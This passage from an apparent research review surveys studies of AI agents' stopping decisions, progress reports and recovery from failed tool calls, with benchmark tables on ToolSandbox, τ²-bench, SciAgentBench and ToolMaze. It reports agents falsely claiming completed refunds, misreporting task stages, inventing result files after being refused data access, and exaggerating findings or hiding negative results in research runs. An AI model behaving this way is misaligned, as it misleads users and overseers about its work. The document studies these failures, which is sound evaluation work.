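A check has value only if it can change what the agent does next. If the agent will move on whatever the frequencies turn out to be, calculating them wastes 2 minutes. Wang and colleagues show formally that a check does not change the expected loss of a fixed action, when averaged over all the check's possible results.

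They also built this calculation into software that decides whether an agent may act on remembered facts. On 640 test cases from ToolSandbox, a benchmark of tool use, the software spent 33.9% less on checks than a fixed policy with the same information, and neither allowed a harmful action. But the software let the agent proceed in only 44% of cases, and the fixed policy in 39%, so both were safe partly because they often refused.

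An agent that looks only one check ahead can miss useful combinations of checks. Reading the log or calculating the frequencies might not change the decision on its own, even though doing both would settle it. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) describes a similar limit for agents that can pass a problem to a stronger model. A one-step rule ignores the option value of continuing, which is the chance that further evidence will resolve the doubt without asking the stronger model. The general principle, which *Scores Are Not Decisions* (2026) formulates for tool calls, is that an agent should stop exactly when continuing cannot do better after subtracting the cost of further calls.

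### Agents that recognise useless results and continue anyway

To follow such a rule, an agent has to judge the evidence and then act on its judgement. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) measured these two abilities separately in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*. They gave agents a search tool, a budget of eight actions and questions that required facts from two Wikipedia paragraphs. In some runs the tool failed and returned unrelated paragraphs. After every result, they asked the model, in a copy of the conversation, whether the result was useful, so the question did not affect the real run.

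All seven agents labeled the failing tool's results useless 97% to 100% of the time. Yet after five useless results in a row, five of the seven answered at most 7% of questions and otherwise kept searching. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached this point on 284 questions and answered only one unprompted, though it got 114 right from memory when the scaffold forced it to answer.

An agent that stops at a fixed time can appear to be responding to bad results, because bad results also accumulate over time. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared runs at the same step. In one group, every result so far had been useless. In the other, the latest result was useless but an earlier one had been useful. An agent that responds to accumulating failure should stop more often in the first group. Without help, the four open models they tested stopped less often in that group, by 2 to 11 percentage points.

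Giving the agents more information changed when they stopped but rarely made them respond to the evidence. When the prompt included the budget, the three smallest models tended to answer on the last permitted action, and doubling the budget moved their answers from the eighth action to the sixteenth. Writing the stopping rule into the prompt worked only partly, and so did stating a price for each call. Even when given a running count of useless results, the small models did not use it to decide when to stop. When the tool failed throughout, Qwen3-32B answered from memory on 97% of questions with reasoning switched on, compared with 11% without it. However, with reasoning on, it also stopped early when the tool was about to recover.

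Applying the rule in the scaffold worked. After five consecutive useless results, the scaffold blocked every action except giving an answer. This raised Claude Haiku 4.5's success rate from 50.1% to 59.8%, averaged over working, failing and recovering tools. Claude Sonnet 5, the only model that partly followed the evidence unaided, gained 11 percentage points when the tool failed throughout, but its overall gain was not significant.

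A chemist's agent usually can't answer from memory when its tools fail, so these gains won't carry over directly. The limit of five also suited this test because any tool that recovered did so after at most three failures. The gap between judgement and action is the more general result. Under the checking rule, even an accurate judgement has no value if it doesn't change the agent's next action.

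### How often agents stop at the wrong point

Agents often claim success when they have failed. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, examined 9,876 customer-service runs by eight models, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. In 45% to 48% of the failed airline and retail runs, the agent's closing message reported a completed action, such as a refund, but the final state of the database contradicted it. Across all three domains tested, this happened in 616 runs, about 6% of the total.

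In the third domain, telephone support, only 3% of failures were of this kind. The simulated customer could operate the phone and see whether the repair had worked, which may explain the difference, but one domain is weak evidence. In separate runs of older models such as GPT-4o on everyday apps, 75.8% of the failures with an explicit status report were marked "success".

Newer models still sometimes report success after failing. *CodeActionBench* (2026) gave each agent 75 attempts at tasks with a robot arm and asked it to report success or failure at the end of each. GPT-6 Astra claimed success in 54 of its 55 successful attempts and 3 of its 20 failed ones. Claude Opus 5 claimed success in 36 of its 37 successful attempts and 13 of its 38 failed ones. Success claims were therefore correct about 95% of the time for GPT-6 Astra and 73% for Claude Opus 5.

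Some agents have the opposite problem and keep going after they reach the goal. In *Done, But Not Sure* (2026), agents moved through simulated rooms and had to report when they had finished. InternVL3.5-38B reached the goal in 399 episodes but never reported it in 201 of them, mostly because it kept walking around. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed to report in only four. These episodes would not count as termination misses, since the agent produced no final output.

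### Training a model to know when it has enough information

One remedy is to train the stopping decision directly. Liu, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *CaRT*, did this for medical diagnosis, where a model reads a conversation between a doctor and a patient and decides after each answer whether to diagnose or ask more. The training aims to maximise

E[ Σₜ γᵗ · 1{aₜ = terminate} · r(x, yₜ) ],

where x is the problem, yₜ is the answer the system would give at step t, and r is its reward. The indicator 1{…} equals one at the step where the model stops and zero elsewhere. The discount γ, a number of at most one, penalises delay. With γ = 0.95, a question that raises the chance of a correct diagnosis from 60% to 70% is worth asking, because 0.95 × 0.70 = 0.665 is more than 0.60. A question that raises it from 80% to 82% isn't, because 0.95 × 0.82 = 0.779.

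A model that simply copies good stopping points can learn the wrong cue, for instance that long conversations are ready for a diagnosis. CaRT therefore trains on pairs of nearly identical conversations:

1. Another model attempts a diagnosis 50 times after each answer, which gives a success rate for every point in the conversation.
2. The researchers pick a point where one answer raised the success rate by at least 50 percentage points, and label it "terminate".
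3. GPT-4o replaces the last question with a different one until the success rate is below 30%. This version gets the label "continue".
4. GPT-4o writes an explanation for each label, and the model learns to produce the explanation and then the decision.

Qwen2.5-3B trained with CaRT stopped at better points than either the original model or a version trained on randomly chosen examples. It also had a higher success rate than a rule that always stopped after a fixed number of questions equal to the trained model's average. The original model rarely stopped, while the version trained on random examples became more likely to stop as the conversation grew longer, whatever the patient had said. On skin diseases, which the training data did not cover, the CaRT model still had an advantage, but a smaller one. The method also worked on competition mathematics, where a small model had to decide when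 to stop reasoning.

The pairs contributed more than the explanations. Liu and colleagues tested whether each model could distinguish a conversation with enough information from its altered version. The original model was right 56.7% of the time, a model trained on pairs without explanations 84.9%, and the full version, with explanations, only 66.3%. They argue that the explanations produce internal representations that generalise better, but their test of this used only about thirty conversations.

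Both models were small, and the method needs problems with known answers to calculate the success rates. Simulations could easily provide suitable pairs. For example, two records of the reaction-energy run could be identical except that the ethane optimisation returns `converged: true` in one, labelled "advance", and `converged: false` in the other, labelled "repair". Nobody appears to have trained an agent for scientific procedures in this way.

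### Where scaffolds get their stop signal

An agent's own decision matters all the more because most scaffolds rely on it to end the run. For *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, Wang, Wang and Wu (2026) surveyed 17 widely used frameworks for building agents. In 13 of them, the usual stop signal comes from the model:

| What ends a normal run | Frameworks |
|---|---|
| A reply without a tool call | OpenAI Agents SDK, Claude Agent SDK, LangGraph's ready-made agent, LangChain, Vercel AI SDK, Agno |
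| A call to a special "finish" tool | smolagents, Google ADK, AutoGPT |
| An agreed phrase in the model's text | CAMEL, AutoGen |
| A signal from the model, form undocumented | MetaGPT, Mastra |
| The framework's own state or a counter | LlamaIndex, Dify, Semantic Kernel |
| Undocumented | CrewAI |

CAMEL, for example, ends the loop when a message contains "CAMEL_TASK_DONE". Several frameworks also limit the number of turns, which stops a runaway agent but doesn't show that the task is complete. The researchers chose the frameworks for their wide use rather than at random, so the figure of 13 out of 17 applies only to this group.

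They also read the source code of five agent systems in deployed products, such as voice assistants and coding tools. All five check whether the model has called a tool. In OpenHands, a coding agent, a text reply without a tool call sets the run's status to "finished", which the code defines as having completed the current task. A run is therefore marked "finished" even if the model has only paused halfway to comment on its progress, although the program has a separate "stuck" status.

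### Progress reports on τ²-bench

If a scaffold lets the model decide when a step is finished, the model should be able to track how far the task has got. Wang, Wang and Wu tested this on the telephone-support tasks of τ²-bench, the successor to the customer-service benchmark τ-bench. They told each agent to end every message to the customer with one of four tags: still gathering information, ready to act, acted but not finished, or completed. They determined the correct tag by replaying the conversation up to that point in a fresh copy of the environment and reading its state. The state doesn't show whether an agent is still gathering information or ready to act, so they accepted either tag before the first action.

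Of eleven models that ran the full set of tasks, four usually left the tag out. The other seven included it at least 93% of the time, but their accuracy depended strongly on the stage:

| Correct reports | Before acting | Mid-task | After completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 90.6% | 5.8% | 88.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.4% | 11.5% | 87.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.5% | 42.3% | 67.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 99.6% | 100.0% | 48.1% |
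| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 98.6% | 74.1% | 63.8% |

Claude Opus 5, which ran 106 comparable tasks, had the same pattern as the last two models, with 94.7% mid-task and 63.6% after completion. The older models went wrong in the middle of the task, while the newest ones went wrong at the end.

When the older models misreported their progress mid-task, they mostly reported a stage that was too early. Among the five models that did worst at this stage, 82% to 90% of the wrong reports referred to a stage before the first action, and 10% to 18% claimed completion. A scaffold that acted on these reports would more often repeat work than stop early. In 67% of GPT-4.1's runs with at least two mid-task reports, all of those reports were wrong, so waiting for the next report would often fail to reveal the error.

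Forgetting the instruction can't fully explain the mid-task errors, because the same models recovered at the end of the task, when the instruction was furthest back. Reasoning may help, but the test does not isolate its effect. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 returned no reasoning, and GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash ran at the lowest reasoning setting available. Grok 4.6, which always reasons, was right about half the time mid-task.

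The newest models' errors after completion may partly come from differing definitions of "completed". The benchmark counts a task as complete as soon as the phone works, even if the customer hasn't confirmed it. Of GPT-6 Astra's 70 errors, 42 were in reports before such a confirmation and 18 were in reports after it had handed a customer to a human. It never used the "completed" tag in those 60 reports. A careful human might also wait for the customer's answer before closing the case. Similarly, a laboratory agent might treat a reaction as unfinished until an analysis of the product comes back. Whether that is an error depends on the criterion for completion, which somebody has to state.

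Some failures are only errors of format. GPT-6 Astra wrapped every reply in JSON, so the strict parser found no valid tag and scored it 0% at all three stages. GPT-5.6 Sol did the same in about a third of its replies. The table shows both models' figures after software removed the wrapper. A scaffold that used the strict parser would have missed every correct report from GPT-6 Astra.

A wrong report doesn't mean the task fails. In one run, GPT-5.5 completed the task even though both of its mid-task reports were wrong. The tags did not control the run in this test, so the test measures whether reports are accurate but not the harm that inaccurate ones cause.

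### Reports at fixed points in a task

Natural conversations contain few reports at some stages, so Wang, Wang and Wu also built StageIF, a test with scripted histories. Half of its twelve tasks involve scheduling and half involve customer support. In a typical task, the user asks the agent to move a meeting and then notify the participants. The researchers stop the script at five points and ask the model for its next turn. At four points the model should write a message with the correct tag, and at the fifth it should call a tool and write no tag.

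Six of the seven models in the main test were significantly less accurate before the end than at the end, by 29 to 89 percentage points. The seventh, GPT-5.5, showed no significant difference. DeepSeek V4 Pro reported correctly 81.9% of the time while waiting for the user, 5.8% when ready to act, 14.0% after the first of two actions and 75.0% at the end. Claude Opus 5, tested in a later group, scored 98.8% at the end, so its weakness on τ²-bench doesn't appear in every setting.

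In most of these failures, the agent omitted the tag or called a tool instead of reporting, and wrong tags were much rarer. StageIF therefore measures whether an agent follows the reporting rule as much as whether it knows the task. An agent that notifies the participants without first reporting that it is about to do so breaks the protocol, but it may well know which step it is on.

Simple fixes helped little. Telling the model the true stage left most of the gap, and a reminder at the end of the history raised the score by at most 9.3 points. Asking the model directly about the stage recovered many missing reports. It named the right stage in 98% of a sample of 2,654 such requests, though the right answer was always that it needed more information. In another sample of 820 cases, models that had already claimed completion too early repeated the claim every time they were asked the same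 question. Asking an agent whether it is sure may therefore recover a report it forgot, but it is a poor way to correct a wrong one.

The surrounding context can also lead a model to report falsely that a step is complete. When the researchers withdrew a tool the model still needed and stated that another system would handle the remaining step, false reports of completion rose from 6.2% to 64.4%. Some models may have taken "completed" to mean that nothing was left for them to do. The same ambiguity could arise when a scaffold disables a broken tool halfway through a procedure.

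### Comparing stop rules by completed tasks

In a final experiment, the stop rule did control the run. Eight models worked through the twelve tasks six times under each of four arrangements, and the researchers read success from the state of the environment:

| Who decides whether to continue | Tasks completed | Runs stalled |
|---|---|---|
| The model, through a required tag | 40.8% | 33.3% |
| The model, by calling a tool or not | 53.8% | 45.5% |
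| The scaffold, from the task's state | 40.8% | 59.0% |
| The scaffold, with permission to use default values | 81.1% | 18.6% |

Under the first rule, a missing tag ended 22.7% of runs, while a premature claim of completion ended only 1.6%. The second rule avoids missing tags, but every text reply passes control to the user. In nearly half of the runs, the simulated user had nothing to add, so the task stopped.

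Under the last two arrangements, the scaffold checked whether both steps were done and, if not, told the model to continue. They differed only in a sentence that let the model fill in missing details with default values, which doubled the success rate. The user's messages under the first two arrangements already gave this permission, so the fairer comparison is between 81.1% and 53.8%. Even these two results differ in more than the stop rule, because the scaffold also prompts the model to continue. The method also requires a state that software can read, which exists only where somebody has defined what a finished step looks like. For the geometry optimisation, a scaffold could read `converged` itself, but it would need another test to reject ethane with its hydrogen atoms lined up.

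## What happens after a failed call

When a call fails, the agent can still save the run if its next action deals with the cause. It has to notice the error, work out the cause, and then change an argument, change the method, or stop and report the problem.

*SciAgentGym* (Shen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) includes the record of a run in which an agent responded well to one error and badly to another. Claude Sonnet 4 had to find the visible wavelengths that a thin film reflects most strongly. Its first call returned a programming error that didn't point to any particular argument. The agent switched to a similar tool, which gave both wavelengths, 392 and 653 nanometres. It then asked for the whole reflectance spectrum, but wrote the limits of the wavelength range as text, "380" and "750", instead of numbers. The tool reported a type error in this argument. The agent changed the limits to "380nm"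 and "750nm", which were still text, and got the same error. The agent still answered correctly, because it didn't need the spectrum.

The right response depends on the kind of error. Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026), in *Same Error, Different Recovery*, distinguish four kinds, shown here with examples from the geometry optimisation:

| Kind of error | Example | Right next action |
|---|---|---|
| Transient | The connection to the cluster drops. | Repeat the same call. |
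| Fixable | The message says that `max_steps` must not exceed 500. | Correct the argument. |
| Unrecoverable | The user has no permission to run jobs. | Stop and tell the user. |
| Ambiguous | The program exits with an error code and no explanation. | Depends on the context. |

Repeating a call isn't always safe, even after a transient error. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) deals with tools that carry out an action but return an error or time out. If an agent resends such a call, a cluster may run the same job twice, or a pipetting robot may add a reagent twice. The paper proposes a wrapper that checks whether the intended result already exists before allowing a retry.

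### How much recovery adds over ten steps

In the simple model where success is p^n, one failed step ends the run. Now suppose the agent detects a failure with probability d and may retry once, and the retry succeeds with probability r. Then

success per step = p + (1 − p)·d·r.

With p = 0.95, d = 0.8 and a retry as likely to succeed as the first attempt (r = 0.95), the chance of completing a step is 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.988. The chance of completing ten steps rises from 60% to 0.988¹⁰, or about 89%.

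Of the 1.2% of steps that still fail, most (1.0% of all steps) are failures that the agent never noticed. More retries therefore help very little, and better detection would help much more. With unlimited retries and the same rate of detection, the success rate per step is 0.95 / (1 − 0.05 × 0.8) = 0.9896, and ten steps succeed 90% of the time.

The calculation assumes that the agent never mistakes a success for a failure, that a failed attempt does no lasting damage, that enough turns remain for the retry, and that steps are independent of each other. Its most doubtful assumption is that the retry is independent of the first attempt, because an agent that misunderstood a tool once will often misunderstand it again. If only half of the retries succeed, the ten-step figure falls from 89% to 74%, and if one in ten succeeds, it falls to 62%. *Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) cites Yang's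 analysis of programming tasks, in which assuming independent retries overestimated the chance of success within three attempts by 17.4 percentage points.

### SciAgentBench: success with and without tools

Shen and colleagues measured how well agents recover from failed calls in scientific tasks. They built SciAgentGym, an environment with 1,780 tools for physics, chemistry, biology and materials science, many of them based on established packages such as RDKit. Each tool has typed inputs and outputs and returns a diagnostic message when a call fails. The accompanying test, SciAgentBench, has 259 tasks with 1,134 sub-questions. An agent solves a task only if it answers every sub-question correctly.

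The agents worked in a ReAct-style loop with native function calling. They wrote a plan, then made one tool call at a time, for at most 50 rounds. They saw only the tools relevant to the task, so the test does not measure whether an agent can find the right tool among 1,780. For comparison, the models also attempted the tasks by reasoning alone.

| Success rate, % | No tools | With tools | Tools, up to 3 steps | Tools, 4–7 steps | Tools, 8 or more steps |
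|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 32.3 | 41.3 | 58.8 | 38.4 | 34.6 |
| Grok 4.1 | 30.4 | 40.3 | 50.0 | 43.9 | 28.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4 | 35.9 | 57.4 | 36.5 | 20.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B (Instruct) | 23.0 | 23.9 | 57.1 | 22.6 | 4.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 18.4 | 23.4 | 44.4 | 25.2 | 7.0 |
| Average of 19 models | 23.3 | 28.3 | 47.4 | 28.0 | 16.4 |

Tools raised the average success rate by 4.9 points. Claude Sonnet 4 gained the most, 13.5 points, while Gemini 2.5 Pro with extended thinking gained nothing. GPT-5 solved almost a third of the tasks without any tools.

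A constant error rate per step doesn't explain the decline on longer tasks. If all the short tasks had three steps and all the long ones eight, a constant error rate would lower GPT-5's success rate from 58.8% on short tasks to 24% on long ones, but its actual rate on long tasks was 34.6%. For Qwen3-VL-235B, the same calculation gives 22%, but the actual rate was only 4.6%. The two models did about equally well on short tasks, so success on short tasks is a poor guide to how well a model will do on long ones.

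The absolute scores are low partly because the researchers kept only hard tasks, discarding any on which four frontier models averaged more than 50%. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were two of the four, which puts them at a disadvantage against models not used in the selection. The filter may also exaggerate the benefit of tools, since the researchers appear to have tested the models without tools and so removed tasks the models could solve unaided.

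Most of the models date from 2025, and nobody appears to have published SciAgentBench scores for newer ones. Later benchmarks such as *SciWorkBench* (2026) use different tasks, so their results can't update these figures.

### What the models did after 6,617 errors

Shen and colleagues used four measures to analyse 6,617 errors from these runs. Let aₜ be the agent's action at step t and yₜ its outcome. The percentages are medians across the models.

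- **Adaptation, 32.9%:** P(aₜ₊₁ ≠ aₜ | yₜ = fail), the share of errors after which the agent did something different.
- **Tuning, 6.6%:** P(yₜ₊₁ = success | yₜ = fail, aₜ₊₁ ≠ aₜ, same tool), the share of changed calls to the same tool that succeeded.
- **Switching, 15.3%:** P(yₜ₊₁ = success | yₜ = fail, aₜ₊₁ ≠ aₜ, different tool), the share of switches to another tool or approach that succeeded.
- **Loop escape, 35.7%:** 1 − P(aₜ₊₁ = aₜ, yₜ₊₁ = fail | yₜ = fail), the share of errors after which the agent did not repeat the call and fail again.

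The median model thus resent the same call after about two thirds of its errors. The difference between loop escape and adaptation is, by definition, the share of errors after which an identical call succeeded. The medians differ by 2.8 points, which suggests that only about 4% of identical repeats worked, although medians of different measures can't strictly be subtracted. The agents mostly responded as if the errors were transient, when most evidently were not.

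When agents did change something, the change rarely worked at once. The next action fixed roughly 8% of errors at most, an estimate obtained by multiplying the adaptation rate by the higher of the two success rates, 15.3%, and adding the identical repeats that worked. The ten-step calculation assumed 76% (d·r = 0.8 × 0.95). With 8%, ten steps would succeed 62% of the time, hardly more than without any recovery. But agents in the benchmark could try more than once, so their eventual recovery rate must have been higher.

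The measures also count errors rather than runs. One stuck run can contribute dozens of errors, so a typical run may go better than the medians suggest. *LiveClawBench* (2026), a test of personal assistants, uses a measure similar to adaptation: the share of calls after an error in which the agent changed the arguments or switched tools. Neither measure shows whether the change helped.

The chance of a correct action right after an error varied during the run. For Claude Sonnet 4 it was 40% at steps 2–3, 57% at steps 6–7, 9% at steps 8–9 and 63% at steps 10–12. For Qwen3-VL-8B it fell from 29% to 10% and stayed low. Shen and colleagues interpret Claude's dip at steps 8–9 as a difficult phase that strong models can get through. The dip may also be partly chance, because the later figures come only from runs that lasted that long and had an error there.

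### Repeated calls and failed runs

Qwen3-VL-8B made an average of 16.55 tool calls per task and solved 23.4% of the tasks, while GPT-5 made 3.41 calls and solved 41.3%. The relationship across all 19 models was much weaker. The correlation between the number of calls and success was −0.18, so the number of calls accounts for about 3% of the variation in success. With so few models, a correlation this weak could easily arise by chance.

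Even a strong correlation between the number of tool calls and failure would not show that the calls cause failure. An agent that can't solve a task keeps calling tools until it reaches the limit, so failing can itself increase the number of calls. Hard tasks also need more calls and have lower success rates, and a weak model may choose both poor calls and poor answers. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to vary the number of calls while keeping the model and tasks the same.

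One task in the benchmark asked how many chlorine atoms a compound contains, given its mass spectrum. GPT-5 solved it with one call. GLM-4.6V extracted the same peaks for 31 rounds and got the same result each time, then sent empty arguments until it reached the 50-round limit. The thinking version of Qwen3-VL-8B tried eleven times to extract peaks, using different thresholds, without success, but then found the right answer another way. Gemini 2.5 Pro didn't loop, but it got the answer wrong after three calls.

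Some loops contain no errors. In a mechanics task, a Qwen3-VL model with 8 billion parameters spent its last 44 rounds recalculating the same two shear stresses. Every call worked, so none of the four error measures would register this loop.

*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (Jha, Arora and colleagues, 2026) found similar behaviour in ReAct agents that diagnosed faults in cloud software. About 12% of GPT-OSS-120B's tool calls duplicated earlier ones, and most of the duplicates repeated calls that had failed. But repetition was a poor predictor of failure. Gemini 3 Flash repeated steps in 71% of its failed runs and 59% of its successful ones. Confirming an incorrect result was a much better predictor, occurring in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones.

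Both o4-mini and Claude Opus 4.5 also abandoned their stated plan in more than half of cases. Jha and colleagues give three reasons: the plan no longer fitted the evidence and the agent hadn't updated it, the agent forgot earlier steps as the context grew, or it decided too soon that it had found the cause. Dropping a step that new evidence has made unnecessary is sensible, so the rate of abandoned plans isn't an error rate.

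### Recovery in 2026 models

The best evidence on newer models comes from tests with everyday tools, such as those for travel booking and stock prices. *When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) introduces ToolMaze, a benchmark in which chosen tools fail in a controlled way. A failing tool either returns an error message or silently returns a wrong result, and the fault either disappears after the first call or is permanent. The nine models tested included GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

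The recovery rate is the share of runs with a fault in which the agent dealt with it, by retrying, finding another route, or giving up when there was none. When the prompt warned that tools might fail, the average rates were:

| Recovery rate | Error message | Silent wrong result |
|---|---|---|
| Fault disappears after one call | 81% | 28% |
| Permanent fault | 38% | 18% |

So retrying after a temporary error works about as well as assumed in the ten-step calculation. Finding another method is much harder, and agents seldom recover from an error that produces no message.

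Agents struggle after a failed call partly because they don't expect tools to fail. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 77.0% of tasks when there were no faults, but 49.0% when there was a temporary, explicit error. A warning in the prompt raised the success rate on tasks with that error to 75.5%.

Zhu and colleagues also score how inefficiently agents recover, from 0 to 1, where lower is better. If c is the number of calls from the fault to the end of the run and c\* is the minimum needed, a successful run scores 1 − c\*/max(c, c\*), and a failed run scores 1. An agent that succeeds in eight calls where four would do scores 0.5. Scores were highest for silent, permanent faults, averaging over 0.7.

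Larger models recovered better, but only slightly. Among six open-weight models, a tenfold increase in size was associated with a 17.9-point increase in success on tasks without faults, but only a 4.9-point increase in recovery. This is weak evidence for a general law because there were only six models and they also differed in their training.

### How the record of an error affects the next call

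Scaffolds normally keep the failed call in the history, followed by the error message. Gumaan tested six very small models, with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters, and found that this made them more likely to repeat the call. The probability of the failed call, among four possible actions, rose from 0.06 before the attempt to 0.54 after the error.

To find out why a failed call becomes more likely to be repeated, Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement. The call was still much more likely than before the attempt, and its presence in the context accounted for 83% of the increase. These models tend to copy text they have just seen, and the error message does little to counteract this.

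Replacing the exact call with a description of what had failed removed 76% of the effect. Telling the model not to repeat the call didn't help. Deleting the failed attempt made exact repeats 2.6 times as frequent, because the model then had the same context that had led to the error.

Larger models can have the opposite problem and retry too rarely. In tests by Woo and colleagues, five of six open models with 7 to 35 billion parameters repeated a call after a transient error in at most 37% of cases, although repeating it was correct. The researchers then had the software restate the error in a new user message and add one sentence of advice, for example that the same call should now succeed. They kept the failed call in the history because, when the software removed it, two Llama models almost never stopped after unrecoverable errors.

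On ToolMaze tasks with explicit errors, this message raised the success rate by 14.2 percentage points for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 percentage points for models with 32 to 70 billion. Its effect was clearest when a data service refused a coding agent access. With the message, the agent reported the problem in all 12 runs. Without it, the two models made up a result file in 33% and 50% of their runs.

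The advice largely specifies what the model should do, so these results don't show that the models diagnosed the errors themselves. The software also has to classify each error from its wording, and it gave the right advice for only 29.8% of the explicit errors in ToolMaze. If tools reported the kind of error in a separate field, the software wouldn't have to guess it.

### Training on errors and corrections

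Shen and colleagues tried to improve recovery by training. Their method, SciForge, generates examples from the tools themselves:

1. It builds a graph that links two tools whenever the output of one has a type that the other accepts as input.
2. It samples a chain of compatible tools from the graph and runs it in SciAgentGym.
3. If a call fails, it corrects the inputs and runs the same tool again. The example keeps the failed call, the error message and the successful correction.
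4. A language model writes a question that the chain answers, without revealing the intermediate results.

The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B on 11,074 such examples and compared the result with versions trained on other data:

| Training data | Success rate with tools |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 23.4% |
| Non-scientific tools, such as calendars and web search | 18.5% |
| Scientific tools, without errors | 26.6% |
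| Physics tools only | 28.2% |
| Chemistry tools only | 28.2% |
| All scientific tools, with errors and corrections | 30.1% |

Examples without errors account for 3.2 of the 6.7 points gained, and errors with corrections account for the other 3.5. But 3.5 points correspond to about nine tasks, a difference that could arise by chance in a single comparison. Adding the corrected errors raised the score in chemistry from 26.4% to 35.2% but lowered it in materials science from 14.7% to 9.1%.

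The improvement over the original model is more convincing, particularly on tasks with eight or more steps, where success rose from 7.0% to 20.3%. Success hardly changed on tasks with up to three steps. We would expect this if the training mainly helped the model keep making progress in long runs, but either better planning or better recovery could explain it. The reported scores come from the best checkpoint, so they are probably somewhat too high. The training examples also came from the same environment as the test, so the gain may be smaller with unfamiliar tools.

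## How often agents complete scientific procedures

GPT-5 solved 41% of the tasks in SciAgentBench, which gives the agent a clear question, suitable tools and an answer that software can check. In real research the agent also has to choose a method, prepare the data and decide when the procedure is finished. The few studies of such work count success in different ways, so their percentages can't be ranked against each other. One requires all three trials of a task to succeed, another compares the agent's output with that of a reference script, and the largest counts failures instead of completed tasks.

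### One hundred research tasks

The largest study, *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, August 2026), turned 100 published papers from seven scientific fields into tasks. Each task gave the agent the field's beliefs before the paper and the open question, but not the paper's method or result. The agent had up to four hours to form a hypothesis, search for evidence, write and run code, analyse the output, write a report and review it. Thirty tasks had a score to improve, and the other 70 were open-ended.

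Eight agents attempted every task once, giving 800 runs that averaged 92 steps. Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Sonnet 5 and four Chinese models ran in the scaffold Claude Code, GPT-5-mini ran in Codex, and Gemini 3.5 Flash ran in Gemini CLI. Experts drew up a list of 45 failure patterns from the runs. A judging agent based on Claude Opus 5 then inspected each run's logs, code, data and report and matched the problems it found to the list. Three experts also labelled 50 runs, and the judge agreed with them on 92% of the decisions about whether a given pattern was present.

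| Share of runs with the failure | All eight agents | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found a severe flaw in its own work but didn't fix it | 82.5% | 84% | 87% |
| Exaggerated findings or hid negative results | 78.1% | 86% | 69% |
| Drew a conclusion that the output doesn't support | 77.5% | 80% | 73% |
| Wrote code that differs from the method it described | 72.1% | 63% | 54% |
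| Tested a model on its own synthetic data or used a shortcut | 69.0% | 65% | 66% |
| Left code errors or numerical instability | 25.8% | 8% | 32% |
| Delivered broken or missing files | 25.1% | 8% | 38% |
| Gave up early | 16.1% | 7% | 44% |
| Mishandled its software environment | 12.0% | 4% | 30% |

Claude Opus 4.8 was much better than GPT-5-mini at engineering and far less likely to give up, but it was no better overall on the failures in the upper half of the table. Engineering problems made up 7.9% of the failures across all eight agents. The rest concerned the link between claims and evidence, the depth of reasoning, and scientific integrity.

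The absolute frequencies are probably too high. The judge had instructions to report 25 to 40 distinct problems per run, and software normally rejected an analysis with fewer than 28. After a rejection, the next attempt had to contain at least five more problems. A judge with this quota will find faults in good work too, and Fei and colleagues did not run the same process on human research for comparison. The differences between agents are more informative, since the same judge assessed all eight.

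The first row of the table also partly reflects the task instructions. In the last stage, the agent had to append a review naming the weakest point of its argument, but the instructions for that stage did not tell it to correct the report. An agent that followed them exactly could easily fall in that row.

Fei and colleagues attribute the common failures to the models because all eight agents show them. But each model ran in only one scaffold, so the experiment can't separate the model's effect from the scaffold's. For example, GPT-5-mini might have given up less often in Claude Code.

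### Runs that ended too soon

The judge found that the agent had given up early in 129 of the 800 runs, and recorded a qualified finding in another 108. Each agent had 100 runs. Excluding the qualified findings, the number of cases ranged from 6 for Claude Sonnet 5 to 44 for GPT-5-mini, with 23 for Qwen3.7-max. The category covers agents that stop at the first difficulty, so these figures don't include every run that ended before the work was done.

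In the clearest early stop, Qwen3.7-max quit after four turns and about 65 seconds. It had written a hypothesis, rejected an alternative and stated what would prove the hypothesis wrong. It then said it was ready for the next instruction, but nobody was there to give one. Because the reply contained no tool call, the scaffold ended the run. The agent had written no code, and its answer file was empty. Fei and colleagues say that limited time and tokens may explain some early stops, but this run had used less than half a percent of its four hours.

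Two other runs ended similarly, although the study classifies them under different patterns. Qwen3.7-max started a forecasting job in the background and asked the user what to focus on next. The scaffold then ended the run and killed the job. Claude Sonnet 5 began to train a model and set a timer to resume later. The container shut down first, so the agent submitted no predictions, but the run's status file recorded "success" because the process had exited without an error. In all three cases the agent acted as if it were in a conversation that would continue.

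A run can also fail because its final answer is formatted incorrectly. Gemini 3.5 Flash completed a largely sound study of chemical transition states but left out two pairs of brackets in its answer file. The scoring software could not read the file and gave the run zero. A validator like those that check tool calls would have caught the error while the agent could still correct it.

### Single-cell analysis with three kinds of control

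Narrower procedures are easier to score. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLM-based agents for single-cell omics analysis*, collected 50 tasks in which biologists analyse measurements from individual cells, such as the activity of their genes. Each task has a real dataset, a main analysis tool and a reference script. The eight models dated from 2024 and 2025 and included GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 3.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-3 beta. They ran in three scaffolds that decide in different ways whether the task is finished:

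- In the ReAct scaffold, a single agent judges whether it has met the goals in the prompt.
- In the LangGraph scaffold, fixed rules take several agents through the plan. A run succeeds only if every planned step executes without an unresolved error.
- In the AutoGen scaffold, a manager agent chooses the next step and confirms the end.

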